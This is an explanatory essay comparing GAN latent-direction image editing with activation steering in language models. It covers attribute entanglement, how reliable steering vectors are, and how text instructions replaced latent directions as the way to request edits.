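In a longer paper, Shen and colleagues also scored the real photographs and found nearly the same correlations. The generator had learned which attributes occur together, and the directions reflected this.

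Their formula for attribute scores explains why the angle matters. If the score for glasses is λ₂(n₂·z), then moving a code by α along the age direction n₁ changes that score by

λ₂α(n₁·n₂)

Moving a code along one direction leaves its position along another unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles. If the cosine between the age and glasses directions is 0.38, each unit of movement towards old age also moves the code 0.38 units towards glasses.

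Adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but making a face older barely changed the glasses score, even though the formula suggests that side effects should occur in both directions. Part of the reason may be that λ differs between attributes, so the same movement changes one score more than another. The generator's response is also only roughly linear.

The pattern comes from the training data, so it can differ between datasets. Smiling and gender were almost uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but were correlated in FFHQ, the set of photographs used to train StyleGAN. An editor who found a direction in one generator that changed the smile without changing gender could not count on finding one in another generator.

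### Subtracting the overlap

Shen and colleagues' remedy was to remove from one direction whatever it shared with the other:

n′ = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Take an invented latent space with only two dimensions, where the age direction n₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and the glasses direction n₂ is (1, 0). Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. The corrected age direction is

n′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

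Suppose that a face has the code (−0.5, −1), and that a positive score means the face has the attribute. With λ set to 1 for both attributes, the edits work out as follows:

| Edit | New code | Age score | Glasses score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (−0.5, −1) | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Add 2n₁ | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Add 2n′ | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.18 | −0.5 |
| Add 3.125n′ | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.9 | −0.5 |

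The plain edit crosses both boundaries, so the older face wears glasses. The corrected edit doesn't change the glasses score, but it has to move the code 2.5 units instead of 2 to reach the same age score. If c is the cosine between the directions, the corrected edit has to move the code 1/√(1 − c²) times as far as the plain one. That factor is 1.25 when c is 0.6 and about 3.2 when c is 0.95. Long moves are risky because they take the code into regions where the generator had little training. If the two directions coincide, n′ is zero and no edit remains. Shen and colleagues thought this would rarely happen in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

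The correction also protects only the attributes someone thought to list. In one example, the group changed a person's apparent gender while holding age and glasses fixed, but the hair blended into the background. They suggested finding a direction for the background and subtracting it as well.

A more serious failure occurred in StyleGAN's W space, where nearly all the directions were already perpendicular to each other. Making a face older could still add glasses, because the age direction had come to include them even though it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Subtracting the overlap between the two directions therefore changed almost nothing. Perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the edits are independent, and the only sure check is to look at the pictures.

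### Training a code to come apart

Another approach was to train a model so that its code was separated from the start. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, wanted each number in a VAE's code to respond to a single property of the picture, such as the position or colour of an object. They changed one term in the quantity that training maximises:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

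The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the picture x from its code z. The second measures how much the encoder's distribution of codes, q(z|x), differs from a standard distribution p(z) whose coordinates are independent. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β reduces how much information the code can carry and pushes its coordinates harder toward independence. Higgins and colleagues expected this to lead the model to give each independent property its own coordinate.

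The β-VAE trained on CelebA used a β of 250. In an ordinary VAE, the number that turned a face also changed its expression, its gender and whether it wore glasses. The β-VAE had separate numbers for head rotation, expression and hair style, but another number still changed age and gender together, from an elderly man to a younger woman. The model also lost fine detail because its code carried less information. The best β differed between datasets, and choosing it required some labels or a person to inspect the pictures.

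Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method of this kind can be guaranteed to work from pictures alone. For any code with at least two independent coordinates that vary continuously, infinitely many other codes have the same distribution and can produce the same pictures, even though every coordinate of each new code depends on every coordinate of the original.

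A small case shows why. Let a stand for age and b for hair length, and suppose that both are independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Define two new numbers:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that takes u and v can compute a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 and produce the same picture as before, but changing u alone changes both age and hair length. The pictures alone don't determine which pair of numbers a training method should learn.

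Locatello and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random starting points and seven datasets of simple objects such as toy shapes and cars. The random starting point and the setting affected the result more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

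The theorem does not rule out methods that use labels or make assumptions about the data. InterFaceGAN used labels, and StyleGAN's layers build in the assumption that coarse and fine features are separate. Sparse autoencoders for language models learn without labels, but they assume that only a few features are active at once. That assumption may suit many concepts, but nothing guarantees that the learned features are the ones a developer wants to steer.

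### Attributes that need a curved path

A straight direction can also fail because the attribute does not lie along a straight line. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, replaced the single direction with a small network f that chooses a new direction at every point:

dw/dt = f(w) / ‖f(w)‖

Here w is the StyleGAN2 code and t is the distance travelled. If f is constant, the path is a straight line and the method reduces to adding a vector. Training rewarded changes to the chosen attribute, as judged by a classifier, and penalised changes to the others. It took about 30 minutes per attribute on one graphics processor.

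The group then asked 21 people to compare edited pictures of faces and outdoor scenes, and collected about 1,000 answers for each. The table gives the curved path's lead in percentage points over InterFaceGAN and over a straight path trained the same way.

| Pictures | Compared with | Better change of attribute | Better preserved the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 |
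| Faces | Straight path, same training | +10 | +5 |
| Outdoor scenes | InterFaceGAN | +47 | −20 |
| Outdoor scenes | Straight path, same training | +48 | +31 |

InterFaceGAN preserved the outdoor scenes better mainly because it often made no visible change to them. Comparing the curved path with the other straight path is more informative, because only the shape of the path differs. Curvature helped a little for faces, where much of the curved path's lead over InterFaceGAN probably came from better training. It helped a great deal for outdoor scenes. When the target was lush vegetation, the straight methods tended to make the existing ground greener, while the curved path added trees and grass.

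InterFaceGAN's straight line edited smiles and bushy eyebrows about as well as a curved path did, but it did worse on wavy hair and grey hair. Khrulkov and colleagues argued that grey hair is linked to the look of the whole face, so changing it makes the person look older. Yet Wu and colleagues had found a single StyleGAN2 style channel that controlled grey hair. The two results are compatible because Khrulkov's group worked in W and Wu's in StyleSpace. Whether an attribute needs a curved path depends partly on the space being edited, so a failed straight edit in one space does not rule out a successful one in another.

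### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

In language models, a steering vector can push some answers away from the behaviour it is meant to produce, which is a worse side effect than adding unwanted glasses to a face. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested for this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and personality traits. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues on two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

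For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. If the vector works, the line slopes upwards. In several of the sets, it sloped downwards for almost half of the questions. The averages that earlier papers reported had hidden this. (A downward slope does not always change the chosen answer, because a model that strongly prefers one option may go on choosing it.)

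Some of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, not on the behaviour itself. Tan and colleagues had balanced the questions so that this answer was A as often as B, but the vectors still worked better on some sets when it was B and on others when it was A. Balancing the examples does not remove the problem because the problem is how easily the model moves towards each letter, rather than which letter it prefers to begin with.

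The sets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the behaviours or the questions. The vectors kept much of their effect when the group added new instructions to the prompt, but on average they worked less well, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

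*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) repeats the test on 36 of these sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers and was tested on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions overall, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

Reversals were more common in sets where the differences between paired activations varied more in direction. A steering vector is the average of these differences, so it can be a poor fit for some of them. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences (4, 1) and (−2, 1). Their mean is (1, 1), and its dot product with the second difference is −1. If each difference points in the direction that strengthens the behaviour for its question, adding the mean weakens the behaviour for the second question. In the sets that were hardest to steer,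 many differences were nearly perpendicular to their average.

Steering was also more reliable where the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector. The related thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this with

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean positions of the two clusters along the line and σ₊ and σ₋ their spreads. If the means are 2 apart and both spreads are 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the clusters barely overlap. If both spreads are 2, then d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

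A lack of examples is also unlikely to explain why the vectors were unreliable. For most sets in the thesis, a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs, so more pairs of the same kind would have given nearly the same vector. This supports the thesis's explanation that no single direction represents some behaviours well, much as no straight line in W worked well for wavy hair.

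That explanation fits the measurements, but they are correlations, and another cause could produce the same scatter. As Tan and colleagues also suggested, a set of questions may mix several behaviours under one name, each of which might be easy to steer separately. The evidence is also narrow, because both studies used Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, and scored single letters or words instead of longer answers. The exact share of reversed questions may differ in current models. The diagnostic is still useful, since anyone can measure how well the differences agree before steering and discard the vector if agreement is low.

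### Damage to the rest of the answer

A vector that produces the intended change may also make other aspects of the output worse. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how much steering degrades the writing. They steered four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, towards ten topics such as coffee, snow and yoga, using 210 open-ended prompts. Another language model rated each continuation for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated well with those of human judges (0.71 to 0.94).

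As the group increased the steering strength, the topic appeared more often until the effect levelled off, while the ratings fell. At high strengths, every method they tested ended up producing repetitive text. A vector for yoga made one model repeat the word "initially" and say nothing about yoga. When the group tried to add religion to a fact about musical instruments, one continuation included the question "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?"

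Bhalla and colleagues blamed some of the weak results on accidental patterns in the contrasting examples. They also trained probes that recognised sentences about each topic with 100% accuracy, including sentences not used in training. Steering with the probes' directions still took large changes to the activations. A direction that identifies a concept perfectly may therefore be poor for producing it, just as an accurate boundary between faces with and without glasses did not ensure a clean edit.

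Coherence ratings don't measure knowledge or reasoning, which can get worse even when the prose still reads well. For example, Yuan and Vlachos's vector for contradictions produced well-formed but wrong answers. DeepMind researchers who steered Gemini also recorded lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. AxBench, a steering benchmark, scores both whether an answer contains the concept and whether it still follows the instruction, because improving one often worsens the other.

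Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, offer an explanation for such losses. When a layer multiplies an activation x by its weights W, the result is a sum:

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each number xᵢ sets how much of column Wᵢ goes into the result, and different columns make different output words more likely. A steering vector changes all the numbers together, including ones that are irrelevant to the task or hinder it.

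They tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by steering one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 128 dimensions:

| What they steered | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| Whole head, method of Li and colleagues | 71.56% |
| Whole head, a later method called SADI | 73.70% |
| Dimension 84 alone | 74.53% |

Some of the other dimensions lowered accuracy when steered alone. Steering four helpful dimensions together gave higher accuracy than steering dimension 84 alone, and adding two harmful ones lowered it again. Dimension 84 was the best of the 32 that the group tried in this head, so its small lead over SADI may be partly luck. The finding that some dimensions in a single head raise accuracy while others lower it is more reliable, and it recalls the clean edits that Wu and colleagues got from single style channels.

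### Steering less

Most of the remedies restrict where, when or how strongly the vector acts. Conditional steering adds it only if a test on the activations detects the right kind of input:

h′ = h + αv if c·h > τ, otherwise h′ = h

Here c is a direction that identifies the relevant inputs and τ is a threshold. For example, a developer might strengthen refusals only when a request looks dangerous, leaving answers about cooking unchanged. This limits the damage to other inputs to the extent that the test is accurate, but it doesn't help with relevant inputs for which the vector shifts the output in the wrong direction. The test can also require solving the original task. Applying the contradiction vector only to contradictions would preserve accuracy on all other inputs, but identifying the contradictions is the very task the vector was meant to improve.

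Another approach is to train the vector to disturb less of the model's work. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained vector at only a few tokens of the prompt. The steered prompt still influences the answer because the answer's tokens attend to it. Turner and colleagues also steered only the prompt in 2023, but they took their vectors directly from recorded activations instead of optimising them for the task.

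They train the strength α together with the direction v. Developers usually choose α afterwards by generating hundreds of steered answers for every vector, and a value that suits one vector may ruin the answers produced with another. Training both is delicate because the model receives only their product. If both learn too fast, the steering becomes unstable, and if one learns too slowly, it contributes nothing. Bao and colleagues analyzed very wide networks and concluded that one learning rate should fall as the other rises. Developers still have to tune the learning rates for each model and layer, but can then reuse them for every new vector.

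With this training, vectors added only to the prompt did better on AxBench than vectors added at every token. They also gave a better tradeoff between preserving the model's general abilities and resisting attempts to suppress the steered concept. The effect held in Qwen2.5-32B with texts of about 1,000 tokens, which is short for a model that processes long documents. The approach also requires training, unlike activation addition.

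Feng and colleagues instead adjust the strength to each activation. Their method, AUSteer, picks at most 100 dimensions across the model by comparing good and bad answers in pairs. It counts how often a dimension is higher for the good answer, and steers the most consistent dimensions by

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

where γᵢ is larger for more consistent dimensions and negative for those that are usually lower in good answers. If γᵢ is 0.45, an activation of 2 rises to 2.9, while an activation of 0.1 rises only to 0.145. The same setting thus makes a large change at tokens where the dimension is active and almost none elsewhere. Feng and colleagues report that AUSteer beat methods that steer whole blocks on commonsense questions, mathematics and open-ended writing.

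Unlike adding, multiplying cannot change a dimension that is at zero. It can also move a dimension in the wrong direction. Suppose a dimension is usually −0.5 for good answers and −1 for bad ones. Because it is consistently higher for good answers, γᵢ is positive, but multiplying then moves −0.5 to −0.725, closer to the value for bad answers.

These methods reduce side effects by changing less of the model, but each needs something extra, such as a reliable test, training or a search through dimensions. None of them makes a single direction capture a behaviour that is spread across several.

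### Whether entanglement drove people away from GANs

The timing suggests that entanglement alone did not cause the decline of GAN editing. GAN edits were becoming cleaner shortly before text-based editing replaced them. By 2020, editors could subtract one direction from another, restrict a change to a few layers or adjust a single style channel. If side effects had been the main complaint, people should have been most likely to leave in the early years, when the edits were worst.

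The text-driven editors that people moved to also make unrequested changes. They learn from pictures in which age, grey hair and glasses still go together, so a request to make someone older can add glasses, and the editor may alter the background too. Users accepted these flaws because they could ask for almost any change. Entanglement was therefore probably a nuisance that people tolerated in portraits. It may have mattered more for outdoor scenes, where straight directions often failed to make the requested change at all, but people mostly used directions to edit faces.

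This evidence is indirect because it rests on when people left GAN editing and what they chose instead, not on their stated reasons. Still, it gives little support to the idea that side effects ended GAN editing and will therefore end activation steering.

Side effects could still be a bigger problem for steering than they were for GANs, because they are harder to see. Unwanted glasses on a face are obvious, but text may look normal even when a steering vector reverses the intended behaviour on a third of questions or lowers accuracy on a subject nobody thought to check, so a developer can discover these effects only by testing.

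## How text instructions replaced directions as the way to request an edit

The fourth possible cause of the decline is the interface, meaning the way users requested edits. Before anyone could make a new kind of GAN edit, clean or entangled, someone had to find a direction for it by collecting labelled faces or trying out sliders one by one. Users could then choose only from the attributes that had been prepared, so they could not ask for a mohawk if nobody had found a direction for one. With text instructions, users can ask for anything the model has learned to draw.

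### Asking StyleGAN in words

Researchers had been editing GAN pictures from written descriptions since at least 2017, and by 2020 TediGAN did so in StyleGAN's latent space. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argued that preset directions severely limited what users could do, and connected an unchanged StyleGAN2 to CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. Each network turns its input into a vector, and a picture's vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector of a phrase that describes it. CLIP can therefore score how well a picture matches almost any phrase, which removes the need for labelled examples of each attribute.

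The most direct use of that score is to search for a code whose picture matches the phrase:

min over w: D(G(w), t) + λ₁‖w − w_s‖ + λ₂L(w)

Here t is the phrase, D is the distance between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the phrase, and w_s is the code of the original photograph, obtained with e4e. The second term keeps the new code near the old one. L uses a face-recognition network to measure how much the face has stopped looking like the same person. Patashnik and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.005 for "a man with a beard", but to zero for "Beyonce", since that edit is meant to change who the person is. The search took 200 to 300 steps for each photograph and was sensitive to both λ settings.

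StyleCLIP also trained a small network, the mapper, for each phrase. It takes a code w and returns a step M(w), and the edited picture is G(w + M(w)). Because the step depends on the face, the mapper could fit a curly hairstyle to each person. But the average cosine similarity between steps for different faces ranged from 0.73 for "purple hair" to 0.84 for "curly", so each mapper had learned something close to a single direction.

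This led to the third method, which computes a single direction from text. For a car, it subtracts CLIP's vector for "a car" from its vector for "a sports car", after averaging each over a bank of sentence templates to reduce noise. The result, Δt, represents the requested change in CLIP's space. To translate it into StyleSpace, the group raised and lowered each style channel in 100 pairs of generated pictures and recorded the average change in CLIP's vector for the picture, Δi. The channel's entry in the new direction is then

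Δs = Δi · Δt if |Δi · Δt| ≥ β, otherwise 0

The edit uses a channel only if changing that channel alters the picture in roughly the way the text describes, and a threshold, β, sets how close the match must be. With a high β, the phrase "grey hair" changed only the hair colour, while a lower β also changed the wrinkles and the shape of the face.

| Method | Preparation | Time per edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
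| Search for a code | none | 98 seconds |
| Mapper | 10 to 12 hours for each phrase | 0.075 seconds |
| Direction computed from text | 4 hours, once | 0.072 seconds |

An edit with the third method is still G(s + αΔs), an ordinary step along a latent direction. The user types a phrase, and the program computes the direction and adds it. The computed directions worked well for common attributes such as wrinkles. For "Trump", the direction gave people blonde hair and a squint but missed his likeness, which the mapper captured better. Patashnik and colleagues also could not expect edits to go beyond what the generator had learned. They easily turned tigers into lions but had less success turning tigers into wolves.

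In December 2021, Abdal, Zhu and colleagues introduced *CLIP2StyleGAN*, a method for finding and labelling StyleGAN directions automatically, though even with perfect labels users would still have had to choose from a list. They applied principal component analysis to CLIP's vectors for 70,000 photographs of faces, then had a program search CLIP's vocabulary for words that matched each component. To get the StyleGAN direction, they trained a linear classifier on the pictures at the two ends of a component. The resulting "kids" edits had a CLIP score of 0.83 for showing children, against 0.34 for the GANSpace equivalent, though GANSpace did better on beards, with 0.63 against 0.55. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since CLIP was used both to choose the directions and to score the results.

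### Editing by changing the prompt

A generator that draws only faces cannot act on most sentences. Text-guided diffusion models can, because they learned from captioned pictures of almost everything. At each step such a model predicts the noise twice, once with the caption c and once with an empty caption ∅, and combines the predictions:

ε′ = ε(∅) + s(ε(c) − ε(∅))

When s is above 1, this amplifies the difference the caption makes. Steering with a vector uses the same arithmetic, a scaled difference between two runs. But here the model computes a new difference for every caption at every step, so nobody has to find one in advance or store it.

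Text-guided models were at first much better at making pictures than at editing them. Changing the prompt from "a picture of a cat" to "a picture of a black cat" could produce a completely different cat, even when both pictures started from the same random noise. Some tools required the user to paint a mask over the part to change. Masking was slow, and it hid that part of the picture from the model, so the model could not change an object's texture while keeping its shape.

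Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, found a way to keep the composition without a mask. They worked on Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and changed how its cross-attention layers connect words to places in the picture. Such a layer computes

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and then MV

where Q comes from the picture, K and V come from the words of the prompt, and d is a scaling constant. Each entry of the map M sets how much one word affects one spot in the picture, and V holds what each word contributes. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the spots that form the bear give the most weight to the word "bear". The maps thus record the layout.

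To turn a big red bicycle into a big red car, the program generates both pictures side by side:

1. It starts them from the same noise.
2. At each step, it runs the model on the old prompt and saves the maps M.
3. It runs the model on the new prompt with the saved maps in place of the new ones, but keeps the new V.

The new words then affect the same parts of the picture as the old ones. Reusing the old maps at every step could make the layout too rigid, and a user who asked for a car could get a bicycle. Hertz and colleagues therefore reused the maps only in the early steps, when the composition forms, and let the model compute new ones after that. When the user adds words to a prompt, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the program reuses only the maps for words that appear in both prompts. Scaling the map for a single word, such as "fluffy", makes the ball in the picture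 more or less fluffy.

The method needed no training and no examples, and the survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) credits it with pioneering this use of attention maps. The method also shows that an editor with a text interface can still work on a model's internals, because the user edits a sentence and the program carries out the edit by overwriting activations. However, editing a real photograph still required inversion, and the user had to describe the whole picture to change one part of it.

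### Training an editor to follow instructions

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, removed both requirements by training a model that takes a picture and an instruction such as "make it afternoon" and returns the edited picture. Training data of that kind was hard to collect at scale, so they had other models generate it:

1. They took 700 captions from a large collection of images and wrote, for each, an instruction and the caption that the edited picture should have. For "girl with horse at sunset", the instruction was "change the background to a city".
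2. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples and had it do the same for many more captions, which gave 454,445 examples.
3. They turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures with Stable Diffusion, and used Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the two alike.
4. They trained a copy of Stable Diffusion to produce the second picture from the first picture and the instruction.

How alike the two pictures in a pair should be depends on the edit. Recolouring a coat should leave everything else in place, but moving an object has to change other parts of the picture. Brooks and colleagues therefore made 100 versions of each pair, each reusing the attention maps for a random share of the steps, from 10% to 90%. They then used CLIP to keep the versions in which the pictures changed in the same way as the captions. Training the editor took about a day on eight GPUs.

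The finished model has two inputs to respect, and its guidance formula has a separate strength for each:

ε′ = ε(∅, ∅) + s₁[ε(x, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + s₂[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the original picture and c is the instruction. A larger s₁ keeps the result closer to the original, and a larger s₂ makes the model follow the instruction more strongly. To make this possible, Brooks and colleagues left out the picture, the instruction or both in a small share of the training examples.

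The model had trained only on generated pictures, but it could edit real photographs and paintings in seconds, without inversion. The same 700 handwritten examples served for every kind of edit, whereas Shen and colleagues had needed 20,000 scored faces for each attribute. Users could request an edit that nobody had foreseen by writing another sentence.

Language models had recently been trained to follow instructions, and Brooks and colleagues say this inspired InstructPix2Pix, which applied the same idea to image editing. Text instructions, which replaced latent directions for editing images, were therefore already spreading in language models before activation addition appeared.

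### The editors of 2026

Developers of general AI models now offer instruction-based editing as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) says that the model follows editing instructions over several turns more reliably than before. OpenAI released a newer version, Images 2.6, in November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, gave version 2.5 a line chart and one sentence asking for a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully. The model returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat sitting in front of it, chin in hand, an edit for which no StyleGAN editor had a direction.

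Google's Nano Banana image models are built on Gemini, the company's general model, according to Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) introduced a faster version in February. Google has also added Nano Banana to Google Photos, so people with an ordinary phone can now type what they want changed in a picture (Jacobs, *Google Photos adds Nano Banana AI for conversational photo editing*).

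In October, He, Fu and colleagues tested how well 15 of these editing models and variants carried out requests, using 2,740 tasks of 148 types (*From Evaluation to Evolution*, 2026). They wrote a checklist of separate requirements for each task, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the results from 0 to 5.

| Model | Single pictures | Text in pictures | Several input pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
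| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 4.076 | 4.132 | 4.138 |
| Seedream-5.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 4.029 | 4.291 | 4.095 |
| Nano-Banana-Pro (Google) | 3.882 | 4.116 | 3.877 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct-Distil (open) | 3.841 | 3.742 | 3.327 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (open) | 1.828 | 2.140 | not tested |

The test predates Images 2.6 and does not include Images 2.5. Other 2026 benchmarks have the same leaders, including *MIEScore* (2026), where GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro follow instructions best. Open models lag most on requests that need world knowledge. On these, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) gives Nano Banana Pro 3.89 and Qwen-Image-Edit, the best open model in its comparison, 1.74.

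High scores can hide failed requests. For single pictures, He and colleagues combined the marks as

score = 0.6 × edit + 0.2 × preservation + 0.2 × quality − penalty

where the penalty reflects mistakes specific to the type of task. In one case, a request covered a pair of boots and a ceramic ornament. The model turned the boots silver and left the ornament as it was. The result earned full marks for preservation and quality, but only 2 for the edit and the maximum penalty of 1.25, for a total of 1.95. Among the 644 pictures for which GPT-Image-2 scored 4 or more, 48.9% still failed badly on at least one requirement. The models also face the old trade-off between changing a picture and preserving it. The HunyuanImage model in the table kept the content of most pictures better than its rivals, but on requests to change an action or pose it often left the change incomplete.

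Requests for single pictures in this test averaged 79 tokens, compared with 10 to 16 in several earlier benchmarks, mainly because they also specify what must stay the same. Users can request almost any edit in text, but precise control takes a lot of words, and the best models still miss some of the instructions.

### How far the decline can be measured

No available figure measures the decline of direction editing well. OpenAI's figures show how widely people use text to create or edit images. In September, OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and its developer service, and in November its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion. These totals include new images as well as edits, and they could have grown this much even if as many people as ever were using StyleGAN sliders.

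Paper lists are not much better evidence. Gwern's bibliography of GAN research, the *‘GAN’ directory*, includes 26 entries dated 2023, 7 dated 2024 and 2 dated 2025. This apparent collapse is hard to interpret because Gwern chose the entries, and had already argued in 2022 that the field had abandoned GANs. Many of the entries also concern speech, video or the colouring of line drawings, so the list is of little use for tracking face editing in particular.

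All 15 entries in He and colleagues' comparison take written requests, and none uses latent directions in a GAN. In February 2026, Radu, Song and colleagues, in *Why retrieve when you can edit*, called text-to-image diffusion models the "de facto tools for image editing", but they still edited StyleGAN2 codes because diffusion is slow. Their network sits between StyleGAN's mapping and synthesis networks and changes the style codes to match a written request. It adds about 4.5 milliseconds and 16 million parameters. They tested it only on faces, cats and churches, the kind of narrow collection on which StyleGAN had always worked well.

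Radu and colleagues' work suggests that choosing directions declined more than editing latent codes did. Researchers still edit latent codes where speed matters, but even there the user now writes a request.

### Whether the interface caused the decline

From 2021, StyleCLIP let people type a phrase and get a StyleGAN edit in less than a tenth of a second, while still using latent codes. If the search for directions had been the only trouble with GAN editing, StyleCLIP should have kept people on GANs. They moved to diffusion models anyway, which complicates the case for the interface as a cause. Being able to type any phrase is of little use when the generator draws only faces, so the text interface needed a model with a wide range before it could attract many people.

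Comparing diffusion editing methods doesn't separate the two causes either. Asyrp, which used directions in h-space, and InstructPix2Pix, which used text instructions, both appeared in 2022, and the products that reached the public took instructions. But Asyrp worked on models trained on narrow collections, such as faces, dogs and churches, while InstructPix2Pix was built on Stable Diffusion, which has a far wider range. Asyrp also needed inversion, and InstructPix2Pix did not. The interface does account for one difference, because Asyrp had to train a new network for each attribute and written instructions make that unnecessary.

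The switch to text instructions is still better supported as a cause of the decline than inversion or entanglement, because even researchers who kept StyleGAN's latent codes, including Patashnik's group and Radu's, let users request edits in words. But it probably wouldn't have led nearly everyone to leave the field without the wider range of the new generators. The two changes came together, so we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

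### Steering arrived after the text prompt

In language models, unlike GANs, text instructions came before steering with vectors. When Turner and colleagues described activation addition in May 2023, people had been typing requests to ChatGPT for about half a year. They worked on GPT-2-XL, an older model that was not trained to follow instructions but also took text as input. Nobody had controlled language models mainly by vectors, so text could not replace vectors in that role.

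This changes what the history of image editing predicts for steering. GAN editing lost users who had adopted latent directions when there was no good way to request an edit in words. Anyone who steers a chatbot today already has a prompt box and has decided that a vector is worth the extra effort for that task. A better text interface could still persuade some of them to switch, but they can't switch because text has newly become an option, which was part of why GAN users did.

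The same cause makes it hard for steering to spread, though. A newcomer has to be better than the established method at something people want, by enough to repay the effort of learning it. Written requests set a high standard on convenience, because the user supplies almost nothing else:

| What someone must supply | GAN direction | Steering vector | Written instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
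| Examples | labelled pictures, or sliders to try and name | from one pair of contrasting prompts to several hundred | none, or a few in the prompt |
| Place | a latent space and sometimes a range of layers | a layer and the token positions | nothing |
| Amount | a strength | a strength | wording |
| Access | the generator, and a code for each photograph | the model's activations | a text box |
| After a change of model | a new direction | a new vector and new tests | the same text and new tests |

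Examples for steering are easier to obtain than those for GAN editing were, because a language model can write them in minutes, while finding a smile direction required pictures that a person or a classifier had labelled. Activation addition, with its "Love" minus "Hate", is close to StyleCLIP's "a sports car" minus "a car", which also begins with a few words. Choosing the layer and strength is harder. People who write prompts also have to revise them, but they can read the wording and guess what is wrong with it, which they can't do with a vector of 4,096 numbers.

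### Who can reach the activations

Lack of access to a model's activations limits steering more strictly than the factors above. Developers who run an open model such as Llama on their own machines can add a vector with a few lines of code. A typical online chat service only accepts and returns text, so its customers cannot steer the model, however good their vectors are. Few people who edited faces had this problem, because anyone could download StyleGAN.

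The developer of a closed model can steer it for the public. In May 2024, Anthropic did this for a day with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strongly amplified a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. People could talk to it but could not choose another feature or change the strength, and Anthropic offered it as a research demonstration. In December 2024, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, opened Ember, a service that let developers look up named features of two Llama models and raise or lower them. Neuronpedia, a public website, has let visitors do something similar with open models.

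StyleCLIP let people edit faces by typing a description instead of searching for a direction, and feature search does the same for developers who steer language models. But StyleCLIP also gave StyleGAN a new ability, because StyleGAN could not take text instructions on its own. Language models already can, so a developer who types "cheerful" into a feature search box could have typed it into the prompt instead. Feature search makes steering easier, but the reason to steer has to come from what the vector does once it is applied.

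### What steering saves in tokens and computing

One possible reason is that an instruction takes up space in the prompt and the model has to process it, whereas a vector adds no tokens. A model the size of Llama 2 7B performs about two operations per weight for each token, or some 14 billion, so processing a 100-token instruction takes about 1.4 trillion. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, less than a millionth of the operations the model already performs for that token.

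Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens, the user's question 100, and the answer 300. The model processes 500 tokens with the instruction and 400 with a steering vector in its place, a saving of 20%. The percentage saved shrinks in longer conversations, because the model reads the instruction once while the rest of the text keeps growing.

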